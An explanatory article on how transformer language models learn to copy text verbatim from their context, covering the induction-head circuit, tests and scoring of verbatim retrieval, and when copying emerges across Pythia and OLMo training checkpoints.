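# When and how transformers learn to copy and retrieve text word for word

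## Copying from context and the attention circuit that does it

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. When part of its input starts to repeat, a trained model can usually continue the repetition exactly, even if the text is a list of unrelated words or nonsense. The model learns to do this during training, and a network with random weights cannot copy at all. Researchers have traced much of the ability to pairs of small components called attention heads, which work one after the other.

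### The model and its training

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and *next-token prediction* means training it to put high probability on the token that actually comes next. The tokens the model can use to make a prediction are its *context*, which in GPT-2 is limited to 1,024 tokens.

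*Surprisal* measures how poorly a model predicted a token. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, define it as −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave the actual token given all the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of ten bits. The *loss* is the average surprisal over many tokens.

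Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes. For each *update*, the training program runs the model on a *batch* of text, calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the loss on that batch, and makes the change. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights that the developers save during training. Pythia is a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak, 2024) reports that one Pythia update covers 2,097,152 tokens and that the full run takes 143,000 updates, or about 300 billion tokens. The developers released 144 intermediate checkpoints.

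The model represents each position in the text as a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes little more than which token is there. These vectors pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds to them. Each layer contains a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position's vector separately, and *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running sum of these additions, the *residual stream*, as a shared communication channel through which later layers can read what earlier layers added.

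### Retrieval, memorisation and gist

A model performs *verbatim retrieval* when it reproduces the exact tokens that occurred earlier in the same input, in the same order. Armeni and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a short story in which Mary reads a list of words ("patience, notion, movie"), takes a coffee break and reads the list again. Almost nothing in English usage suggests that "movie" should follow "notion", so predicting it in the second list depends on retrieving it from the first.

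*Memorisation* is the reproduction of training text that the current input does not contain. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models (2025)* describes an extreme case, in which a model reconstructed a highly memorised book from a single opening passage. The rest of the book had to come from the model's weights. The prompt and the weights can also conflict. In an experiment that Armeni and colleagues recount, Yu and colleagues gave Pythia models the false statement that the capital of Poland is London, and the models still tended to predict Warsaw.

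The third case is memory of only the gist. For comparison with transformers, a 2022 study by Armeni and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older type of network that keeps a running summary of earlier text. After a list of birds, the LSTM gave somewhat higher probability to more birds. Surprisal dropped by only about 5%, and by about as much when the second list came in a different order, so the network had retained the topic but not the exact words.

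A single transformer can also have separate mechanisms for copying text verbatim and reproducing its gist. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the 32 heads in Llama-2-7b that contributed most to copying single tokens, then prompted the model to repeat a sentence. The model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped a phrase. It could no longer copy lists of random tokens, though it still copied lists of English words, presumably by using their meaning. The two mechanisms were less cleanly separated in Pythia-6.9b. Nonsense text therefore tests verbatim retrieval more directly than meaningful text, which a model can also reproduce through its meaning.

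### The circuit on a five-token text

A *circuit* is a set of network components that together carry out a computation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found the copying circuit in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no perceptrons. If the current token is A, and an earlier A was followed by B, the circuit raises the probability of B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", this rule yields "sat", then "on", then the rest of the sentence.

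Two heads share the work. The *previous-token head* writes into each position which token came just before it. The *induction head*, in a later layer, uses those marks to find the position that followed the earlier A, and promotes the token there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that this is a general rule, with no stored table of word pairs behind it: it applies whatever A and B are. Elhage and colleagues had checked this on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. (Later researchers turned this behaviour into a measurement, the prefix-matching score.)

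Both are ordinary attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It then takes the dot product of the current position's query and an earlier position's key to score how well the two match. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 100% by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current position's vector. A head *attends* to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

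Take the text A B C D A, in a toy language with only these four tokens. The right continuation is B.

The previous-token head acts first. Its queries and keys match on position, so each position attends to the one before it, and its value carries the identity of that earlier token. *Birth of a Transformer (2023)* reports that the head converts this identity to a different code before storing it. The vector at position 2 can therefore hold both the current token, B, and the previous token, A, without mixing them up.

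The induction head then acts at position 5. Each token is represented by four numbers, with A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The head makes its query from the current token, A. Here the query is ten times the code for A, or (10, 0, 0, 0). The head makes its keys from the marks. The mark at position 2 is A, so the key there is (1, 0, 0, 0) and its dot product with the query is 10. Standard transformers divide this by the square root of the key's length, here √4 = 2, so the score is 5. Every other key gives a score of 0.

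| Position | Token | Mark (token before) | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.7% |

The softmax sum is e⁵ + 4, or about 152.4, and e⁵ is about 148.4, so position 2 gets 97.4% of the attention. If its score were 1 instead of 5, it would get only 40%.

The values hold the tokens themselves, without the marks, so their weighted average is almost pure B: (0.013, 0.974, 0.007, 0.007). Suppose the output matrix multiplies this by six and the model applies a final softmax over its four-token vocabulary. B then gets a probability of about 99%, and its surprisal falls from 2 bits, the value for a blind guess among four tokens, to about 0.013 bits. In a more realistic vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that otherwise tie, the same multiplier would give B a probability of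 less than 1%, so a working circuit has to use a much larger multiplier or combine the output of several heads.

Once B is in place, it becomes the current token and the new query. The matching mark is at position 3, so the circuit promotes C. Repeating this step copies a passage of any length that fits in the context.

The simplest version of the circuit matches on only one token. If A has occurred twice, followed once by B and once by D, the positions of B and D each get about half of the attention. Elhage and colleagues found that some two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match on more than one token.

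The same arrangement appears in models trained on ordinary text. *Talking Heads (2024)* identifies such a pair in GPT-2, where head 11 of layer 4 supplies the marks and head 5 of layer 5 reads them.

### Why one layer is not enough

Before any head has acted, the vector at position 2 encodes B and the vector at position 5 encodes A. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the two vectors share no information at that stage, so a query and a key have nothing to match on. The previous-token head's mark creates the link between them. Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, so none can use another's output. The previous-token head therefore has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head.

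One-layer models can copy in a crude way. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly raised the probability of tokens already in the context, but only where training statistics made such a token a plausible successor to the current one. These heads rely on learned associations between particular tokens. They cannot look up what followed the current token the last time it appeared, which is necessary for copying a random string.

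In the induction heads task, a model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that for any one-layer transformer to solve this task on inputs of length n, the product of its number of heads, vector length and bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

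The proof uses a puzzle about messages. Alice holds k secret bits and Bob wants one of them, but Alice must send a single message without knowing which one he wants. That message needs at least k bits. The puzzle can be written as a text made of pairs, followed by a final "?". Bob fills the first place of each pair, with "?" for the pair he wants and 0 for the rest, and Alice fills the second places with her secret bits. If the bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, and the correct answer to the induction task is 0, the bit Bob wants.

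In a single attention layer, each token contributes to a head's average independently of its neighbour. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of the secret bits, round the totals and send Bob a few numbers per head. Bob adds the contributions of the other tokens and computes the model's answer. If that answer is always right, Alice's numbers must carry k bits of information, so the model's size must grow with k. The argument fails for two layers because by the second layer, each of Alice's tokens can carry information about Bob's token beside it.

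Despite the bound, a large enough one-layer model could copy text of any fixed length. A two-layer model can copy without using marks. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm, which also takes two steps, for models whose residual stream contains position codes. In this algorithm, heads pass along the location of the earlier match.

### What the architecture leaves to training

Two layers of attention make the circuit possible but don't guarantee that it will form. The worked example succeeds because every matrix in it was chosen for the purpose. If the marks are erased, all five scores are zero for any query, so each position gets 20% of the attention. If the marks are kept but the query is scrambled, the marks go unused. Neither half does much for copying without the other, and training doesn't directly reward either one, because the objective depends only on how well the model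 predicts the next token.

A 2022 study by Armeni and colleagues supports this. It compared the surprisal of a word list on its second appearance with its surprisal on the first. In a transformer with random weights, the second surprisal was 100% of the first, which means the model retrieved nothing. In GPT-2, it was 3% for lists of ten related nouns. The ratio rose to 90% when the experimenters shuffled the rows of GPT-2's query and key matrices, which destroys the learned matching but leaves the architecture unchanged.

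Depth did not guarantee the ability either. The same group trained a three-layer transformer, which has more than enough layers for the circuit, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called Wikitext-103. Its surprisal on the second list was 85% of its surprisal on the first, whether the words came back in the same order or a different one, so it had learned to expect the words again without learning their sequence. A twelve-layer model trained on the same articles did little better with unrelated nouns, at 88% for a list in its original order and 92% for a shuffled one. GPT-2 has the same twelve-layer design but was trained on a larger corpus of about eight million web documents, and its figures were 2% and 58%. The two corpora differ in content as well as size, so either difference could explain why GPT-2 copies better.

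## How to test whether a model retrieves text word for word

A test of verbatim retrieval needs text that a model can predict only by finding it earlier in the input. If the model could also get the right answer from grammar, topic or memorised training text, a correct prediction is weak evidence of retrieval. Researchers use four main tests. In the easiest, the input repeats a string of random tokens immediately, and in the hardest, the model answers a question about one sentence deep inside a long document. The harder tests are closer to ordinary use, but a model's failures on them are more difficult to interpret because it also needs other abilities.

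### Repeated random tokens

The experimenter draws a sequence of tokens at random from the vocabulary, repeats it immediately, and measures how well the model predicts the second copy. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses sequences of 50 tokens and two measures. *Accuracy* is the share of positions at which the model ranks the right token first. *Mean rank* is the right token's average position when the vocabulary is sorted from most to least probable, so the best value is 1.

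Surprisal helps distinguish a model that retrieves tokens in order from one that retrieves only which tokens appeared. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits. If a model instead spreads its probability evenly over the 50 tokens that appeared, its surprisal is about 5.6 bits. To get close to zero, it must also retrieve their order.

Ordinary passages make a weaker test because a model can guess many of the words without retrieving them. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) repeated Wikipedia passages to a model they had trained with little incentive to copy. Its best accuracy on the repeats was about the same as its accuracy on passages that appeared only once. Tests with real text therefore need the model's accuracy on unrepeated passages as a baseline.

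Small choices in a test's design change the score. Aoyama and colleagues average over every position in the second copy, including the first, where the model can't yet tell that the sequence is repeating. Even a perfect copier would therefore get only about 49 of the 50 tokens right. Şahin and colleagues instead give the model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and score only its prediction of the 25th. An ordinary model with 1 billion weights predicted that token correctly in 93.7% of sequences after 5,000 training updates.

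A model that passes the test can copy an arbitrary string when the repetition is immediate and obvious, but it may still fail when other text comes between the two copies. A model can also fail the test yet still repeat meaningful text, as Llama-2-7b did after Feucht and colleagues disabled its token-copying heads.

### The noun-list test

The story about Mary's word list, from the 2022 study by Armeni and colleagues, adds an interruption and uses real words. The researchers made 23 sets of ten unrelated nouns and rotated each set through all ten positions, so that "patience, notion, movie, …" became "notion, movie, …, patience". In the resulting 230 lists, every noun appeared once in every position, so a noun that is easy to predict could not distort the result for any one position. However, rotation leaves most neighbouring pairs intact, so these lists provide less independent evidence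 than 230 unrelated lists would. A parallel collection used related nouns, such as birds or kitchen tools.

Each story then ended with one of three kinds of second list. For lists of ten unrelated nouns, the figures are GPT-2's median surprisal on the second list as a percentage of its surprisal on the first.

| Second list | Shortened example, after "patience, notion, movie" | GPT-2 | What the condition measures |
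|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | patience, notion, movie | 2% | The full benefit of repetition |
| Reordered | movie, patience, notion | 58% | The benefit of knowing the words without their order |
| New nouns | pleasure, pattern, leader | 96% | The benefit of the setting, with nothing to retrieve |

If the identical and reordered lists had the same score, the model would have retained which words appeared but not their order. If all three lists had the same score, it would have retrieved nothing.

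A model that can retrieve the words from the first list should still predict a reordered list better than a new one. When k nouns remain and their order is unpredictable, its best prediction gives each a probability of 1/k. Surprisal then averages about 2 bits over the last nine of ten nouns, which is 17% of a first-list surprisal of 12 bits. GPT-2's 58% is much higher, probably because GPT-2 put most of its probability on whichever noun had come next in the original order.

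The researchers also varied the lists from three to ten nouns and the text between them from 26 to 435 tokens, but GPT-2's retrieval hardly changed. This counts against the simpler explanation that the model only raises the probability of any noun from about the last 20 tokens. Replacing Mary with John or the colon with a comma also made no difference to GPT-2.

However, Armeni and colleagues note that their 2024 study, which used the first three nouns of each list, tried only one story, only nouns and only English.

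### Two ways to score the second list

The two studies by Armeni and colleagues summarise the result differently. The 2022 study uses *repeat surprisal*, which leaves out the first noun of each list:

repeat surprisal = 100% × (mean surprisal of the second list's remaining nouns) ÷ (mean surprisal of the first list's remaining nouns)

Lower is better, and 100% means no retrieval. The 2024 study uses *repeat loss change*. It divides each noun's second surprisal by its first, averages these ratios over all the nouns, and subtracts the average from one:

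repeat loss change = 100% × (1 − average of the per-noun ratios)

Here higher is better, and 0% means no retrieval. Suppose a model produces these values:

| Noun | First surprisal (bits) | Second surprisal (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| patience | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |
| notion | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| movie | 14 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Repeat surprisal is about 7%, because the mean over the last two nouns falls from 12 bits to 0.85 bits. Repeat loss change is about 78%, because the three ratios average about 0.22. A repeat surprisal of 7% is a reduction of 93%, so the same predictions look much better on the first measure. Nearly all of the gap comes from "patience", without which repeat loss change would be 92.5%.

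The first noun is harder because the model has little evidence yet that the list will repeat. In the 2024 study, a Pythia model with 70 million weights had a repeat loss change of 62% on the first noun and 95% on the third. List length therefore affects the total score. If the model in the table saw ten nouns and did as well on the later ones as on "notion" and "movie", its total would rise from 78% to 88% with no change in ability. Total scores are comparable only between lists of the same length, and results for each position are more informative.

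Averaging ratios can also let a small change on one noun cancel large gains on others. For example, a noun whose surprisal goes from 0.5 bits to 1 bit has a ratio of 2. The 2024 study limits the effect of extreme scores by discarding the highest and lowest fifth of the 230 results before averaging.

### Associative recall

In an associative recall test, the input is a series of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys. After "K 4 M 7 R 2 T 9 M", the answer is 7. The experimenter draws new pairs for every input, so the model can't learn the answers in advance.

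Looking up a value by its key is harder than continuing a repeated string. In a repeated string, each correct token is further evidence that the repetition is continuing, and the model can match several tokens at once. When keys arrive out of order, the model has only one token to match. The induction circuit is still sufficient if the value directly follows the key, but if other tokens separate them, the model needs another way to link the two.

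The right baseline is random guessing among the values in the input, which would succeed 25% of the time in the example. A score well above that shows that the model can look up a value by its key, but not that it can reproduce a passage, since each answer is a single token. If researchers train a small network on the task itself, its success is evidence of what the architecture can learn, but only weak evidence of what models learn from ordinary text.

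Aoyama and colleagues use the term "associative recall" differently, for accuracy and mean rank on repeated random tokens, even though these inputs have no separate keys and values.

### A fact hidden in a long document

In the hardest test, the experimenter inserts a sentence such as "The code for the blue locker is 48213" into a long, unrelated document and ends the prompt by asking for the code. Varying the document's length and the sentence's position shows whether the model retrieves the code less reliably when the sentence is farther from the question.

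The answer should be arbitrary, because the model could answer from its weights if the hidden sentence said, for example, that the capital of Poland was Warsaw. Asking the same question without the sentence measures how often the model guesses correctly.

The wording of the question determines what the test measures. If the input ends with "The code for the blue locker is", repeating the start of the hidden sentence, the model can match those words to the earlier ones and copy what followed. "Which number opens the blue locker?" shares fewer words with the hidden sentence, so the model also has to connect the two by meaning and respond with an answer. A half-trained model might fail this second version even if it copies well.

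Armeni and colleagues make a similar point with a question from a reasoning benchmark, in which Robert woke up at 9am and Samuel at 6am, "so he had less time to get ready for school". To say who "he" is, the model must first work out that 9am is later and then retrieve the matching name. A wrong answer could come from either step, so an investigator who sees a failure on this kind of test should go back to the simpler tests.

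### What an attention score can add

All four tests look at what the model outputs. The *prefix-matching score* looks inside the model, at how closely one attention head follows the pattern of an induction head. The input is a random sequence of n tokens followed by a second copy. If a(i, j) is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, then:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) × the sum of a(i, i − n + 1) for i from n + 1 to 2n

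In the sequence A B C D A B C D, n is 4. Position 5 holds the second A, and the formula uses its attention to position 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which holds the B that followed the first A. If the four weights from positions 5 to 8 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the head's score is their average, 0.6.

With n = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. The highest score Şahin and colleagues found in an untrained model with 1 billion weights was 0.076. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), which uses 16 sequences of 128 tokens, counts a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. For previous-token heads, it measures the average attention to the preceding position, with a cut-off of 0.5. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) uses maps of the attention weights as well as scores, and the maps confirm that the heads attend to the right positions throughout the second copy.

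A high score shows where a head attends, but copying also requires the head to make that token more likely. Olsson and colleagues point out that separate matrices control a head's attention and its output, so a head can attend perfectly to B and still make B less likely. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little incentive to copy, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores suppressed the right token, compared with two of the top ten in an ordinary model.

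For this reason Olsson and colleagues require an induction head to pass a second test, a *copying score*. This measures how much the head's output raises the *logit* of the attended token, which is the model's score for that token before the final softmax. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), about 51 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were in the top 5% on each measure, but only 7 were in the top 5% on both. The copying score usually captures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it misses effects that pass through later layers.

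*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for dropping the second requirement because prefix matching alone is the better marker. It cites Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads one by one, starting with the lowest copying scores. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly every head contributes a little. That is a good reason not to use the copying score to pick out a few special heads. But prefix matching still doesn't measure copying, because many heads that score high on it suppress the token they attend to.

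A low prefix-matching score doesn't prove that a model can't copy. When Şahin and colleagues penalised prefix-matching attention during training, the model's score fell, but it still learned to repeat random tokens. Its heads had shifted their attention by one position and got the information from there.

Counting induction heads can be misleading. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with an extra copying component were better than ordinary models at repeating random sequences, yet they had only 4 induction heads with scores above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Only a model's predictions can establish that it copies text, although head scores can help explain how.

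### Controls

The new-nouns list is a control that changes the text, while two other controls, both from the 2022 study by Armeni and colleagues, change the model. One of these, a transformer with random weights, retrieved nothing, so neither the architecture nor the scoring method alone produced the effect.

GPT-2 with shuffled query and key matrices kept a little of its retrieval ability, but it did equally well on identical and reordered lists, so it retained some information about the words but not their order. This result links ordered retrieval to learned attention, but doesn't show which heads are responsible, because the shuffle affected all 12 layers at once.

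### Errors in reading the results

**Longer context.** By the second list, the model has more text to predict from, and that text signals that a list of nouns is coming. This makes any noun a little easier to predict. The new-nouns condition measures this effect. In that condition, surprisal fell by 4% in GPT-2 and changed by less than 10% in the Pythia models of the 2024 study. A repeat loss change of 8% would therefore be weak evidence of retrieval, while a change of 80% would be far outside this range. Some studies instead compare the loss on early and late tokens of ordinary text, which mixes copying with every other use of context.

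If a model had memorised a list in training, its surprisal would be low on the first reading too, so the ratio would tend to understate retrieval. Armeni and colleagues published all their lists in 2022, so newer models may have seen them. Testing with new random combinations of nouns avoids this problem.

**Tokenisation.** A tokeniser may split "sparrow" into "sp" and "arrow". After "sp", "arrow" is easy to predict without retrieval. Armeni and colleagues add the surprisals of the pieces to get the surprisal of the whole word. If the pieces have surprisals of 11 bits and 1 bit, the word has a surprisal of 12 bits. Counting the pieces separately would give the easy one as much weight as the hard one in an average of ratios.

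**Near-duplicate tokens.** "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, but a model represents them almost identically. Şahin and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.84 between their vectors, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A search for exact repeats would miss such a pair, so a text that seems to contain no repetition could still give the model something to copy. Accuracy counts the wrong variant as a complete failure, even though the two are nearly the same to the model.

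**All-or-nothing scoring.** All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, independently, it reproduces a 25-token passage perfectly only 7% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 78% of the time. Single-token accuracy is all-or-nothing too, since the right token could climb from last place in the vocabulary to second without changing the score. Aoyama and colleagues found that accuracy improved slightly later in training than the right token's mean rank. But mean rank and the best prefix-matching score, which aren't all-or-nothing, also changed abruptly at around the same time, so the scoring alone can't explain the sudden rise in accuracy.

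## How to date the onset from saved checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can date the onset of copying without training a model themselves. They run the same copying test on a series of checkpoints and look for where the score first rises above baseline. This only narrows the onset to the interval between the last checkpoint that fails the test and the first that passes. Many published dates give only the end of that interval, which is one reason they differ.

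### Choosing checkpoints and converting units

Copying appears early, so evenly spaced checkpoints are a poor choice. If 18 checkpoints were spread evenly over Pythia's 143,000 updates, the first one after the untrained network would come at about 18 billion tokens, when most Pythia models can already copy. Logarithmic spacing puts many more checkpoints near the start, because each comes at a roughly fixed multiple of the one before. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, list 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model: update 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth update.

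At 2,097,152 tokens per Pythia update, update numbers convert to tokens as follows:

| Update | Tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.2% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7.0% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

There are no public checkpoints between updates 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. If copying begins in one of those gaps, its date is uncertain by a factor of about two.

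It is best to report the onset in updates, tokens and share of training, because each can mislead when used alone. The share depends on the length of the run, so 6.3 billion tokens is 2.1% of Pythia's run but only 0.2% of a run of 3 trillion tokens. Two models can also rank in opposite orders by updates and by tokens. Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained with smaller batches formed induction heads after more updates but fewer tokens.

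Dating the onset also requires a rule for where the rise begins. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight lines to the curve (flat, rising, flat) and use the first bend. They also describe two alternatives, which are to use the point where the score climbs most steeply or the first checkpoint above a fixed threshold.

The choice matters most when checkpoints are sparse. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked an induction head in Pythia 1B by its *selectivity*, its attention to the correct position divided by what that position would get if attention were spread evenly. Selectivity was 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint, 6.29 billion. Xu's threshold of 50 puts the onset at 6.29 billion tokens, but the bend could be anywhere between the two checkpoints, even just after 1.07 billion.

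### The onset in Pythia

Armeni and colleagues used this procedure in their 2024 study. They gave the noun-list test to eight Pythia models, from the smallest to the largest, at 18 points in training: updates 0, 1, 4, 32, 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 8,000, 10,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000.

Repeat loss change began to rise after about 1 billion tokens. In the larger models it levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, and every model with more than 31 million weights finished near 100%. In the two smallest models, with 14 million and 31 million weights, it levelled off at about 20 billion tokens and finished at around 80%. So beyond a fairly small size, adding weights did not make copying appear earlier.

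In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia models had begun to learn correct word forms, such as "books" rather than "book" after "I love", by about 100 million training tokens. This is roughly a tenth of the way to the onset of copying.

The date also depends a little on the test words. Armeni and colleagues built separate lists from the 500 most concrete nouns (such as "whisky") and the 500 most abstract (such as "spirituality") in a collection that people had rated for concreteness. Between 1 and 2 billion training tokens, repeat loss change was 7 to 17 percentage points higher for concrete nouns. By the end of training, only the three smallest models still had a detectable advantage for concrete nouns, of 2 to 6 points. Armeni and colleagues suggest that concrete nouns occur in a narrower range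 of contexts, where repetition may be more likely, but did not test this. A test using only abstract nouns would probably give a slightly later date.

The same study asked whether copying improves along with other abilities. For six model sizes and 27 checkpoints, it compared the copying curve with the curves for standard benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the checkpoints in the same order. In the 12-billion-weight model, the correlation was about 0.95 for four benchmarks:

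- Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage
- PiQA, on everyday physical reasoning
- SciQ, on science
- the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions

However, any two scores that rise during training will have a high rank correlation, even if one finishes rising long before the other, so the result is only weak evidence that copying supports these abilities. The correlations were unstable on harder benchmarks, where the models did little better than chance.

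### Dates from other studies

The idea of an abrupt onset comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training in 2022. Their main measure, a broad one, was how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) and then stayed constant. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

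Olsson and colleagues called this a *phase change*. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that could explain it. But apart from a few small models trained on a different dataset, all their models trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the similar timing is less impressive than it would be across 34 independent runs.

Later work found that the onset can fall outside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, dated the change by the first checkpoint at which the best prefix-matching score passed a threshold. They got 2 billion tokens for Pythia and 64 million for small GPT-2-type models, and the date changed with batch size. The token count doubled between early checkpoints, so the small models passed the threshold somewhere between 32 and 64 million tokens. Tigges and colleagues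 scored heads in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models.

Xu compared three models of similar size: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE has 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion for any one token. Each test input was a sequence of 256 random tokens containing one pair A B and, later, a second A. Xu dated the induction circuit to the first checkpoint at which at least three heads had a selectivity of 50 or more. That checkpoint came after about 6 billion training tokens for Pythia, 23 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE.

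The OLMoE figure is only an upper bound, because at least five heads had already passed the threshold at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. The same problem affects OLMo-2, a later family. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights could already copy a label from earlier in the prompt at the first checkpoints tested, at 21 billion and 42 billion tokens respectively. According to Shirin Abkenar and colleagues, OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints from the earliest phase of learning either.

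| Models | Source | What the date marks | Tokens | Updates | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M to 12B | Armeni and colleagues | Copying of nouns starts to rise | about 1 billion | about 500 | 0.4% |
| Pythia, larger models | Armeni and colleagues | Copying of nouns levels off | about 4 billion | about 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Pythia, 14M and 31M | Armeni and colleagues | Copying of nouns levels off | about 20 billion | about 10,000 | 7% |
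| Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Tigges and colleagues | Induction heads emerge | soon after 2 billion | about 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Small GPT-2 type | Aoyama and Wilcox | Prefix matching passes a threshold | 64 million | – | – |
| 34 transformers | Olsson and colleagues | Later tokens become easier to predict | 2.5 to 5 billion | – | 1% to 2% in large models |
| Pythia 1B | Xu | Three heads pass a threshold | about 6 billion | 3,000 | 2% |
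| OLMo 1B | Xu | Three heads pass a threshold | 23 billion | 11,000 | 0.8% |
| OLMoE | Xu | Three heads pass a threshold | at most 20 billion | at most 5,000 | at most 0.4% |
| OLMo-2 1B | *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* | Model copies a repeated label | at most 21 billion | at most 10,000 | at most 0.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* | Model copies a repeated label | at most 42 billion | at most 10,000 | at most 1.1% |

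### Why the dates differ

Onset dates for Pythia alone range from 1 to 6 billion tokens, and much of that spread comes from which checkpoints each study examined. Xu's main series has no checkpoints between updates 512 and 3,000. Xu separately checked update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and found a head with a selectivity of 125, well above the threshold. So at least one induction head had formed by then, which fits the results of Armeni and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues.

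Requiring three heads makes OLMo's onset look later than it might otherwise. OLMo's circuit has only three heads at the end of training, so it had to reach its final size to count, whereas Pythia already had five heads above the threshold at its date. If one head were enough, Pythia's date would be at most 2.1 billion tokens and OLMo's would be about 10 billion, with the previous OLMo checkpoint at 2 billion. Another table in Xu's paper has one OLMo head passing by 2 billion, so the gap between the two models could be small. Xu's dates are also based on where heads attend, so they don't establish that OLMo learned to copy later than Pythia.

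Differences in batch size help explain why the onset comes after so few tokens in small GPT-2-type models. They can't explain the gap between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, because both process about 2 million tokens per update. OLMoE processes about 4 million.

Xu lists the training corpus as the Pile for Pythia and DCLM for the other two models. But Pythia and OLMo also differ in architecture, and there is only one run of each, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training text. When Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on a different dataset, the phase change developed the same way.

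The random seed seems to matter less, at least in small models. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six training setups with three random seeds each and got similar onsets within each setup. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M. Nobody has repeated Xu's comparison with new seeds at 1 billion weights.

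### How sudden the onset is

In the larger Pythia models, copying rose from its lowest level to near its highest between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. That is about 1,500 updates, or 1% of training, so the rise looks almost vertical on a graph of the whole run. But it may have lasted three times as long as the training before it.

Only one of the 18 checkpoints, at update 1,000, falls between the start and end of that rise, and none of the other public checkpoints do. The measurements therefore can't show whether the rise was a steady climb over 1,500 updates or a jump within a few dozen. In the two smallest models, the rise was clearly gradual and continued until about 20 billion tokens.

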